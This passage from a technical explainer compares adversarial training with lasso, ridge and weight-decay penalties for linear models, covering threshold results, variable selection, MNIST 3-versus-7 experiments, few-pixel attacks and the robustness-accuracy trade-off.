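\text{ridge regression:}\quad & \frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2\\
\text{square-root lasso:}\quad & \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2} + \lambda\|w\|_1
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying out the first line gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\Big)\|w\|_* \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

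Under an L∞ limit the dual norm is L1, so the middle term is a lasso penalty whose strength is 2ε times the average absolute residual. The penalty is therefore stronger when the model fits badly and weaker when it fits well. Most of the differences between adversarial training and the lasso come from this change in strength.

### When the solutions coincide

If the average absolute residual were constant, the strength of the penalty on the coefficients would be too, and L∞ adversarial training would give the same answers as the lasso. Ribeiro's group proved that this happens when every output yᵢ is positive, every input variable has mean zero, and the fitted coefficients are small enough that ‖w‖∗ is at most yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ for every example.

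The proof is short. By the definition of the dual norm, no prediction w·xᵢ can exceed ‖w‖∗‖xᵢ‖, so the third condition keeps every prediction at or below its true value. No residual is then negative, and their average size is just the average output ȳ minus the average prediction. The average prediction is zero because the inputs have mean zero. So the average absolute residual is ȳ whatever the coefficients are, and the objective becomes, apart from a constant,

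$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + \big(\varepsilon\|w\|_* + \bar y\big)^2$$

For L∞ attacks, adversarial training penalises only the L1 norm of the coefficients, so its solution is also a lasso solution. The matching lasso penalty is λ = 2ε(ȳ + ε‖w‖₁), which can't be calculated in advance because it depends on the fitted coefficients. For L2 attacks, the matching ridge penalty is λ = ε(ȳ + ε‖w‖₂)/‖w‖₂. This penalty goes to infinity as the coefficients approach zero, so adversarial training can shrink them to exactly zero at a finite attack radius, while ridge regression does so only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

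The conditions are restrictive. The model has no intercept, and many analysts would subtract the mean from the outputs, which makes some of them negative. A looser version of the result requires only that each input variable, multiplied by the sign of the residual, averages to zero. Ribeiro's group argue that this is roughly true in large samples when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

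They compared the methods on a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients. It has ten variables (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements), and the output is the progression of the disease a year later. As they varied the strength of each method, the coefficients from L∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's, even where the third condition failed. L2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression, except that all ten coefficients collapsed to zero at a radius of about 0.3, whereas the ridge coefficients shrank gradually. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had already reported this difference. Nobody knows which of the ten variables are truly irrelevant, so the comparison cannot show whether any of the methods identified them correctly.

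### Why irrelevant coefficients become exactly zero

In the lasso, moving a coefficient away from zero by a small amount t costs λt. It pays only if the squared error falls by more than that, which requires the variable to line up well enough with the residuals. The same argument works for L∞ adversarial training. Let aᵢ be the residual after the attack, which has the same sign as rᵢ but is larger by ε‖w‖₁. Coefficient j stays at exactly zero as long as

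$$\frac{\big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,a_i\big|}{\sum_i |a_i|} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

For an irrelevant variable the left side is small, because its positive and negative products mostly cancel.

Adversarial training against an L2 attacker has no such threshold. If the coefficients are (1, 0), raising the second to 0.01 increases the L1 norm by 0.01 but the L2 norm by only 0.00005. Almost any chance correlation improves the fit enough to outweigh that increase, so L2 adversarial training, like ridge regression, leaves a small coefficient on every irrelevant variable.

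When all the coefficients are zero, aᵢ is simply yᵢ. Ribeiro's group proved that adversarial training returns the all-zero model exactly when

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\big\|\sum_i y_i x_i\big\|}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

where the norm on top is the one that limits the attacker. This is why the diabetes coefficients collapsed.

Adversarial training may not remove every irrelevant variable. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under L∞-Perturbation*, studied perturbation radii that shrink as the sample size n grows. If the radius is ε = η/√n for some constant η, the probability that a given irrelevant coefficient is exactly zero converges to a value between 0 and 1. For independent variables of unit variance and Gaussian noise, their limit formula gives 58% for η = 1 and 89% for η = 2. In the setup of one of their simulations, with three relevant variables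 and seven irrelevant ones, the chance of removing all seven at η = 1 is about 2% in large samples.

Xie and Huo also state that adversarial training keeps selecting the wrong set of variables with positive probability, however fast or slowly the radius shrinks. This seems too strong. If the irrelevant variables are independent coin flips, the left side of the zero condition is typically about 1.25/√n or less. A radius of n^(−1/3) is 2.5 times as large at 1,000 examples and 8 times as large at a million, so the chance of keeping any of them goes to zero. But the larger radius also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant variables more. In the simulation with 1,000 examples, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients was 0.24 for a radius of n^(−1/3) and 0.05 for 1/√n.

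Xie and Huo's remedy first runs an ordinary regression to get a rough coefficient ŵⱼ for each variable. Adversarial training then lets the attacker change variable j by up to ε/|ŵⱼ|. Variables that look irrelevant therefore get much larger attacks, which push their coefficients to zero, while variables with large coefficients are barely attacked. Xie and Huo proved that this method selects the right variables with probability approaching 1. It cut the error in the simulation to 0.025.

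On California house prices, the two-step version also had a lower average squared error than the ordinary version at 1/√n when trained on 1,500 examples (0.321 against 0.341). With only 100 examples its error was much higher (0.638 against 0.355), presumably because the first regression was too noisy to guide the second. This method sets the attack limits from the data, so they don't describe what a real attacker could do.

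### Small radii and the jump to a perfect fit

When there are more variables than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. The set with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. As λ goes to zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum-L2-norm interpolator, and the lasso can approach the minimum-L1-norm interpolator. Adversarial training reaches the corresponding interpolator exactly at every radius below a positive threshold.

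A single example shows why. Let y = 1 and let x have length 1. The best coefficients are a multiple of x, say w = αx, and for α between 0 and 1 the attacked residual under an L2 limit is

$$|1-\alpha| + \varepsilon\alpha \;=\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha$$

This is a straight line in α. It slopes down when ε is below 1, so the best choice is α = 1, which fits perfectly, and it slopes up when ε is above 1, so the best choice is α = 0. The solution therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as ε passes 1, which is the length of x. At that radius the attacker can move the input to zero and erase all the information in it. Ridge regression instead gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ.

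With several examples, suppose that the model fits them all and its coefficients have the smallest possible norm, N. It could miss example i by a small amount t and lower its norm by cᵢt in return. The miss raises the attacked loss by about 2εNt/n, and the smaller norm lowers it by about 2ε²Ncᵢt. Missing the example therefore pays only if ε is greater than 1/(ncᵢ). The threshold for the whole data set is

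$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\max_i c_i}$$

Ribeiro's group proved that the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem if and only if ε is at or below this value, provided that no training input is a linear combination of the others. Under the lasso or ridge regression, missing one training output by t adds only t²/n to the loss. For small t, this is less than the resulting reduction in the penalty, so neither method ever fits the training data perfectly.

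The two thresholds can also coincide when there is more than one example. If the n inputs are orthogonal and all have length L, and the outputs are equal in absolute value, then both thresholds equal L/√n under an L2 limit. The model fits the training data exactly below that radius and has all-zero coefficients above it. Ordinary data has a range of radii between the two thresholds.

In synthetic runs with 60 examples, 200 independent Gaussian variables and five repetitions, the training error of the lasso and ridge regression fell gradually as the penalty weakened. With adversarial training, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius.

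This is a weakness when the aim is to ignore irrelevant variables. Below the threshold, the model still fits all the noise, and reducing the radius further changes nothing. The L∞ version typically uses no more than 60 of the 200 variables, but they are fitted to the noise as well as the signal. However, the threshold rises with the number of variables per example. In these experiments, the minimum-norm interpolator became more robust as variables were added, provided the attack used the norm matching the one the interpolator minimised.

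### Setting the strength without knowing the noise

To remove irrelevant variables, the lasso's penalty λ must exceed their chance correlations with the noise, which double when the noise doubles. In the corresponding condition for adversarial training, the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its scale cancels. With 1,000 examples and 200 irrelevant variables of unit variance, the lasso removes nearly all of them at a λ of about 0.19 if the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, and about 1.9 if σ = 10. Adversarial training needs a radius of about 0.12 in both cases.

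Ribeiro's group turned this into error bounds. The error here is the average squared difference between the fitted predictions and the noise-free values w*·xᵢ on the training inputs. For the lasso, they adapted a textbook result:

$$\text{error} \le 8\lambda\|w^*\|_1 \qquad\text{if}\qquad \lambda > \frac3n\max_j\Big|\sum_i x_{ij}\xi_i\Big|$$

For L∞ adversarial training, they proved that

$$\text{error} \le 8\varepsilon\|w^*\|_1\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|\xi_i| + 10\,\varepsilon\|w^*\|_1\Big) \qquad\text{if}\qquad \varepsilon > \frac{3\max_j\big|\sum_i x_{ij}\xi_i\big|}{\sum_i|\xi_i|}$$

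At the smallest allowed settings, the first term of the adversarial bound equals the whole lasso bound. The second term, 80ε²‖w*‖₁², becomes negligible in large samples but doesn't shrink with the noise, so the adversarial guarantee is weaker than the lasso's when the data are nearly noise-free. For Gaussian noise, the right λ is proportional to σ√(log p/n) and the right ε to √(log p/n). Ribeiro's group also showed that, with enough data, this ε is too large for the model to fit the training data perfectly, so it avoids fitting all the noise.

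Both bounds fall only as 1/√n. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved a faster rate when only s of the p true coefficients are nonzero. The error is then of order s log p/n, and no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The radius again doesn't depend on σ. The result requires, roughly, that no small group of variables is nearly a combination of the others. In simulations with 500 variables, eight of which mattered, the error fell at about the predicted rate as the sample grew from 50 to 400. A version that gives the attacker a budget for each group of four variables did better still, because the eight variables that mattered made up exactly two groups.

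Such methods suit genetics because a genome offers far more variables than a study has subjects. Ribeiro's group used 1,000 to 16,000 genetic markers to predict a trait of 504 wheat lines, training on half the lines and testing on the other half. With 1,000 markers, the tuned lasso and tuned L∞ adversarial training both clearly outperformed the minimum-L1-norm interpolator. With more markers, the three methods' performance became similar.

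They also tried setting the radius ε without tuning. Since the true noise is unknown, they replaced it with random Gaussian numbers in the formula for the smallest allowed ε. The result was comparable to a lasso tuned by cross-validation, which tests many penalties on held-out parts of the training data. The method needs no estimate of the noise, but this test did involve some tuning. The theorem's factor of 3 was too conservative, so they replaced it with 0.5 after looking at results.

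*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) later made the approach practical for larger problems. Its method solved the wheat problem in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. With its default radius, adversarial training explained 35% of the variance in the trait, against 38% for the cross-validated lasso, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. None of these wheat comparisons included an attack, so they test only how well the methods handle noise.

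Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to curved functions in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. Kernel methods fit these functions by running linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of transformed features. Attacks on the original inputs are hard to optimise with these methods, so the researchers let the attacker change the transformed features directly. This gives the same simple formula, with the function's norm in place of ‖w‖∗. The resulting loss is at least as high as the loss under any input attack that moves the transformed features by no more than ε, so keeping it low also protects against those attacks.

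The solver runs ridge regression repeatedly, reweighting the examples each round. Each weight is 1 plus ε times the norm divided by the absolute residual, so the examples the model fits best count most in the next round. The default radius again needs no noise estimate, and with it the method often did about as well as cross-validated kernel ridge regression. However, the basic version penalises the function as a whole, so it does not drop individual variables as the L∞ method does.

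### The lasso as a defence against a different attacker

An explicit penalty can be exactly equivalent to training against an attacker. In *Robust regression and Lasso* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor considered an attacker who alters the whole table of training inputs, with one row per example and one column per variable. The attacker can spread the change to each column across the examples in any way, as long as the change's L2 length stays within a limit. The worst attack changes every column along the residual vector, which increases that vector's length by the limit times ‖w‖₁. Minimising this increased length is exactly the square-root lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that adversarial training is the same problem with limits on the rows instead of the columns.

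If an L∞ attacker changes every entry by at most ε, the change to each column has Euclidean length at most ε√n. An attacker restricted only by this column limit can therefore do everything the L∞ attacker can, and can also concentrate the changes on a few examples. The square-root lasso with λ = ε defends against this stronger attacker. For two examples with residuals 0 and 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the root-mean-square error is √5, or 2.24, under the L∞ attack and √2 + 1, or 2.41, under the column attack.

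The square-root lasso also needs no estimate of the noise, because its residual term and the noise's effect on the coefficients scale together. It therefore shares adversarial training's main advantage over the lasso. Adversarial training still has a more realistic threat model, since someone who alters one input at prediction time has no budget to share with other examples. Its objective is also a sum of squares, which Ribeiro's group found easier to solve at scale.

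### When the attack differs from the training

Choosing the wrong norm can do more harm than choosing the wrong method. If a model faces an L∞ attack of size ε, its root-mean-square error rises by at most ε‖w‖₁. Training against L2 attacks controls only ‖w‖₂, and the best general guarantee is then

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt p\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

The two sides are equal when all the coefficients have the same size. A model with 10,000 coefficients of 0.01 has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 100. An L2 attack of size 0.1 moves its prediction by 0.1, but an L∞ attack of size 0.1 moves it by 10. The L∞ attack also has a much larger L2 norm, since it changes every variable. Ridge regression and L2 adversarial training leave many small coefficients like these on irrelevant variables, and they add up. The opposite mismatch, training against L∞ attacks and facing L2 attacks, is harmless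 because the L2 norm is never larger than the L1 norm.

For irrelevant variables that vary, the choice between L1 and L2 matters more than the choice between adversarial training and an explicit penalty. L∞ adversarial training, the lasso and the square-root lasso can all set the coefficients of these variables to exactly zero, but L2 weight decay generally cannot. Adversarial training is better justified than the lasso when the noise level is unknown or when the defender knows how far an attacker can move each variable.

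Removing irrelevant variables and defending against an attacker can require different training radii. The radius needed to remove 200 irrelevant variables falls from about 0.12 with 1,000 examples to about 0.012 with 100,000, while the attacker's radius stays the same. If the attacker's radius is 0.1, training with it would also shrink the coefficients of the relevant variables, and more data would not undo this. Even for defence alone, the attacker's radius is not always best. In the experiments by Ribeiro's group, the training radius that gave the lowest error under attack sometimes differed from it.

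## Telling a handwritten 3 from a 7

The argument over the two defences began with a small task, telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each of the 784 pixels a single weight. The digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels near the edge are black in almost every example. The few examples where they aren't black give training a weak, noisy signal.

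The model misread 1.6% of clean test images. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, it misread 99%.

FGSM also changes the border pixels by the full ε, because it uses only the sign of each weight. Changing a pixel with a tiny weight does little damage, however large the change, so the attack depends less on irrelevant pixels than it can appear to. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, a reply to Goodfellow's group, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor tried a variant that changes pixels with near-zero weights by less than ε. Against a model they had trained with L2 weight decay, the variant produced an error of 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for FGSM, although its change to the image was about an eighth smaller. Nearly all the damage to that model therefore came from changes to pixels that help to tell a 3 from a 7.

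### A penalty that fades

For an L∞ attacker, adversarial training of this model minimises the average of

$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big), \qquad \zeta(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

Goodfellow's paper prints this with the label y in the wrong place, as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). For images with label −1, the printed version makes the attack help the model. The norm also always appears next to the bias, as b − ε‖w‖₁, so training with this formula can cancel the norm by raising b, which leaves the weights exactly as ordinary training would have set them. Galloway's group pointed out the error and gave the correct formula.

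The slip in the formula does not affect the argument that Goodfellow's group built on it. They called L1 decay "more 'worst case'" than adversarial training because the L1 term inside ζ can fade as the margins grow, while a penalty outside the loss cannot. They also warned that this fading is not guaranteed, and that adversarial training will worsen the fit of a model that already fits the data badly.

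The strength of the inner term is easy to work out. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer on an attacked image. At any moment, adversarial training pushes on the weights like an L1 penalty with coefficient

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \varepsilon \times (\text{average of } s)$$

With ε = 0.25, the coefficient is 0.125 for an untrained model that gives every image even odds. It falls to 0.0025 if the average of s is 1%.

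Goodfellow's group argued that the L1 penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are more than two classes. It penalises each class's weights as if the attacker could push every class score in its worst direction at once, but one change to an image can rarely do that. They expected the overestimate to be greater still in deep networks, so the L1 coefficient would have to be much smaller than ε.

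The comparison used a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

This is weak evidence against explicit penalties. Galloway's group objected that it was one result from one trial, and that Goodfellow's group never applied weight decay to the logistic regression model they were discussing. Tanay and Griffin tried the same idea with L2 weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using all ten digits. Raising the decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the clean test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. It also took larger changes to fool the network, and those changes looked more meaningful to people. Tanay and Griffin concluded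 that heavy decay helps in simple networks, but in their experience it helped less as models became more non-linear.

### When the penalty stays

Galloway's group accept that the inner term can fade, but only for predictions that are both confident and correct under attack. With a large ε there may be few of these. Their results support this, since the 3-versus-7 model still misread 29% of attacked test images after adversarial training at ε = 0.25. Each of those images has s above one half. If the training images behave similarly, the effective L1 coefficient never falls below 0.25 × 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.036, so the penalty in this task remains in force to the end of training.

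There is also an exact sense in which the outside penalty is the more pessimistic one. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, draw on a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor about the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin for margins below 1 and zero above that. If no linear model can separate the classes perfectly, then

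$$\max_{\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \text{hinge}\big(y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\Delta_i)+b)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \text{hinge}\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big) + c\,\|w\|_*$$

have the same solution. The attacker on the left has one budget c for the whole training set. Some image is always on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss is a straight line, so the attacker can spend everything there and raise the total by the full c‖w‖∗. Good margins on the other images make no difference.

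Suppose there are 10,000 training images and the L1 coefficient is 0.0025 on the average loss. The shared budget is then 25, and the attacker may use it all on one image by changing every pixel by 25, on a scale where white is 1. Adversarial training limits the change to ε on each image, so on this point Goodfellow's group had the better argument.

### Scaling and shifting

Galloway's group preferred weight decay for a different reason. They describe it as scaling the loss, while adversarial training shifts the data. The scaling half comes from Tanay and Griffin, who write a linear model's margin as the length of the weight vector times the image's distance d from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side:

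$$y(w\cdot x+b) = \|w\|_2\, d$$

Doubling w and b leaves the boundary where it was, but it changes how much each image influences training. An image's pull on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(‖w‖₂d)), which gives these values:

| Length of w | Image 1 unit on the right side | Image 1 unit on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

When the weights are large, training adjusts the model only to correct its mistakes. When they are small, every image has almost equal influence, and w lines up with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The model then has the same orientation as the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the closer class average. L2 decay limits the length of w and so determines where the model falls between these two cases.

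Adversarial training against an L2 attacker leaves the scale alone and replaces d with d − ε:

$$y(w\cdot x'+b) = \|w\|_2\,(d-\varepsilon)$$

Adversarial training moves every image ε closer to the wrong side of the decision boundary, so images less than ε from the boundary count as mistakes. Galloway's group argue that this works only for small ε, because a large ε puts all the data on the wrong side and destabilises training. With an L∞ radius of 0.5, their model learned only noise.

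A short calculation shows why no training method could have succeeded at that radius. Let D be the largest difference between the average 3 and the average 7 at any one pixel. With equal numbers of each digit, the bias cancels, and the average margin under attack is at most

$$\Big(\frac{D}{2}-\varepsilon\Big)\|w\|_1$$

Pixels run from 0 to 1, so D cannot exceed 1. At ε = 0.5 the average margin is therefore never positive, and no model achieves a lower loss than one with every weight at zero. An attacker with this radius can turn every image into the same flat grey. The threat model is at fault because it breaks the rule that an allowed change must not alter the true answer.

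Galloway's group also suggest that a large ε might train the model to favour wrong answers on clean images. The corrected formula shows that the training objective never favours this, because for given weight sizes the loss always falls as the clean margin rises. At worst, the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero and the model ignores the image.

L2 decay fails more gently than L1 decay. Even a huge L2 coefficient only shrinks the weight vector, which still points from the average 7 towards the average 3. A classifier that used the difference between those averages as its weights, with no training, had a clean error of about 5.2%. A large enough L1 coefficient, however, sets every weight to zero.

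### Tilted boundaries

The nearest-centroid classifier matters because, among linear classifiers, it keeps the two class averages as far from the boundary as possible. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, measure how far a model departs from this classifier by the angle between their weight vectors. The cosine of that angle determines the average distance to the model's boundary.

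A boundary can tilt a long way without much effect on accuracy, provided it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. For normally distributed data, let r be the standard deviation in that direction divided by the standard deviation across the original boundary. Increasing the tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the model's answer on this share of the data:

$$\frac1\pi\Big[\arctan(r\tan\theta_2)-\arctan(r\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

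With r = 0.001, increasing the angle from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers, so it would barely affect test accuracy, but it can cut the average distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

Tanay and Griffin used artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels to show what makes a model tilt. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the noisy half weights near zero, so the irrelevant pixels had little effect on its output, even without any special defence. The researchers then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, keeping their labels. With L2 regularisation, the SVM made errors on the corrupted images, and its weights moved only 3 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction. Without regularisation, it used chance patterns to classify every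 training image correctly, including the corrupted ones. Its weights turned by 87 degrees, and changes that people could barely see could fool it.

With 3s and 7s, too, the angle rose as L2 regularisation weakened, from about 4 degrees at the strongest of seven settings to 83 at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At weak settings, training error fell to zero while test error rose, and the weights relied on low-variance directions. The weights never turned towards directions with no variance at all, which give training no signal.

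L2 decay turns the boundary back because it penalises the large weights that low-variance directions need to affect the score. If a direction's standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 1, its weight must be 100 times as large to have the same effect, which makes the squared penalty 10,000 times as large.

That penalty depends on measuring the inputs in raw pixel units. A common preparation step divides each pixel by its standard deviation, and the penalty for using a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01 then falls to 1/10,000 of what it was. When Tanay and Griffin did this, a few pixels around the edge of the image dominated the weights. Clean error was only 1.2%, but the angle was about 86 degrees, and an attacker could change the answer without altering the digit. Rescaling along the principal components instead (PCA whitening) was worse still. It magnified rounding errors in directions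 that should have had no variance, and changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool the model, which still had a clean error of 1.5%.

Adversarial training has an advantage here because the defender can define the attack in raw pixels, before any rescaling. Rescaling then does not change the penalty for relying on a border pixel.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training generally reduces tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it does. Galloway's group believe the opposite, because shifting the classes towards each other pushes the model to use low-variance directions to separate them again. For a linear model under an L∞ attack, the conjecture looks right until the penalty fades, because until then training shrinks the weights of pixels that usually vary by less than ε. Once most images are safe, the pressure to shrink those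 weights nearly disappears, and the model may use a border pixel to fix one unusual image.

### The measured results

Galloway's group tested both defences on the 3-versus-7 task. They set the first L2 model's initial weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained it for 10,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.05. The other models with weight decay started from random weights. They used FGSM with a radius of 0.25 throughout.

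| Model | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of averages, no training | 5.2% | about 60% |
| The same starting weights, then L2 decay | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 decay, λ = 32 | not given | 25% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

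(These values of λ must be on a different scale from the formulas above. If the penalty were added to the average loss, an L1 coefficient of 0.25 would already set every weight to zero.)

Galloway's group present the 59% as a good trade-off, with 40 points less error under attack for 2.4 points more on clean images. Adversarial training cut error under attack by 70 points for about the same increase on clean images. Nearly all of the L2 model's gain was also present in its starting weights. That supports Tanay and Griffin's account of why the nearest-centroid direction is robust, but makes the result weaker evidence for the penalty itself.

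At λ = 3.25, L1 decay did much better than L2 but still worse than adversarial training. At λ = 32, it had the lowest error of all under FGSM, but without its clean error we can't tell whether that robustness was worth any loss of accuracy on clean data. In a later lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow said that a large enough penalty makes a model robust, but that by then its accuracy on clean data is relatively bad, to a degree that depends on the problem.

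Adversarial training clearly beat L2 decay against the attack it was designed for, so the argument that decay is better has to rest on results from other attacks.

### Changing twenty pixels

Galloway's group found that a few pixels dominated the adversarially trained model's weights. They then attacked it by turning the pixels with the most extreme weights white. After about 20 pixels had been changed, the model did no better than guessing. The ordinary model, which had failed almost completely under FGSM, still performed well under this attack. The L2 model was reasonably robust to both attacks.

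The few-pixel attack is a fair test because 20 pixels are too few to turn one digit into another. Goodfellow searched MNIST, leaving out 1s, for the two digits from different classes that differed in the fewest pixels. The closest pair was a 3 and a 7, which differed in 63 pixels.

An example with two kinds of pixel shows why concentrated weights resist many tiny changes but not a few large ones. Suppose 20 pixels average 0.85 in one class and 0.15 in the other, and another 300 pixels average 0.65 and 0.35. Each model below scores an image by adding up how far its chosen pixels lie above 0.5. The image scored here is an average member of the brighter class.

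| | Weight of 1 on the 20 strong pixels | Weight of 1 on all 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the clean image | 7 | 52 |
| Margin after every pixel darkens by 0.25 | 2 | −28 |
| Pixels to turn black before the answer changes | 9 | 74 |

A change of 0.25 to every pixel leaves the strong pixels on the right side of 0.5 but pushes the weak ones across it. Leaving out the weak pixels is therefore the right defence against an L∞ attacker. But the model then relies on only 20 pixels, and an attacker who can turn pixels fully black needs to change fewer than half of them to fool it.

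Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version for two equally common classes. Let t be the model's accuracy, the same for both classes, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the correctly classified images in each. Then

$$\text{average distance} = \frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \text{accuracy under FGSM} \le \frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}$$

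The distance on the left is the L2 distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as zero. For fixed t and averages, it is greatest when w points along the difference between the averages, which usually involves many pixels. The limit on the right is highest when all the weight is on the pixel where the averages differ most. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not prove that sparse models are robust, but it shows which way an L∞ attack pushes the weights.

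If an attacker makes a few large changes, the classifier should instead spread its weights evenly. The dual norm for an L1 limit is the size of the largest weight, and penalising it evens out the weights. Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam and malicious PDF files, where attackers do prefer a few large changes. The spam filter used the presence or absence of 200 words, and the PDF detector counted 114 keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. As the attacker made more changes, the SVM that penalised its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. Models with evenly spread weights are slower and harder to interpret, so the researchers also tried combining this penalty with L1, which gave much sparser models that were still reasonably secure.

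The few-pixel attack is therefore evidence against training for an L∞ attacker, whether the L1 term sits inside or outside the loss. Galloway's group say the attack also breaks models trained with very strong L1 decay. Their main comparison is between L2 decay and L∞ adversarial training, so it changes both the norm and the type of defence. They also trained a model against an L2 version of the training attack, and the weights looked similar, but they gave no few-pixel result for that model.

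Goodfellow conceded in his lecture that defences trained within one norm's limits do not carry over to others. He still preferred L∞ for images because it stops the attacker from drawing or erasing ink by concentrating the change on a few pixels. That is a good reason to use it as a benchmark, but a real attacker need not stay within an L∞ limit.

L2 decay is safer for a linear model when the defender does not know what kind of attack to expect, as long as the inputs are in their original units. Galloway's group reached a similar conclusion from experiments on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training is better justified when the defender knows that an attack can change every pixel a little but no pixel a lot. The two can work together if ε is small, according to Galloway's group, but at ε = 0.25 adversarial training overrode the L2 penalty and produced the same concentrated weights.

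## Features that predict weakly and are easily reversed

Ignoring a weakly predictive feature, unlike ignoring an unused pixel or a coin flip, costs some accuracy on clean inputs.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model of this trade-off. In one version, with numbers chosen to fit the paper's theorems, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.04y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

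A single weak feature predicts the label only 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the expected average four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. But an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.08 can shift every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. The average is then centred on −0.04y, and its accuracy falls to 0.003%.

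No classifier can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct strong feature looks just like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature, so a classifier has to treat the two alike. Following the weak features gives the right label for the clean input and the wrong label for the attacked one. Only 5% of clean inputs have a wrong strong feature, while 95% of attacked inputs have a correct one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% of attacked inputs right, whereas one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% of both clean and attacked inputs right.

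### What each defence does to the weak features

Under L∞ adversarial training, a weak feature with a positive weight w changes the average attacked margin by

$$w\,(0.04-\varepsilon)$$

If ε is above 0.04, the weak feature's average contribution to the margin under attack is negative, and the feature also adds noise. Neither effect can lower a convex loss such as the logistic loss, so the best weight is exactly zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for ε of at least 0.08. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to ε of at least 0.04 and to noise of any shape. The trained model uses only the strong feature, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 95% for any ε between 0.04 and 1.

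The penalty shrinks as the model grows confident, as it did for 3s and 7s. But here the data's pull on the weak features shrinks at the same rate, so the threshold stays at 0.04 throughout training.

Below the threshold, the weak features are still worth using. At ε = 0.03, the best mix of strong and weak features correctly classifies about 96% of attacked inputs and nearly all clean ones.

An explicit penalty does not depend on ε. It favours the features that contribute most to the score per unit of penalty. The table compares two ways of adding 1 to the score of a typical input with label +1.

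| | Strong feature only | All 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each feature | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Sum of squared weights (L2 penalty) | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1 penalty) | 1 | 25 |
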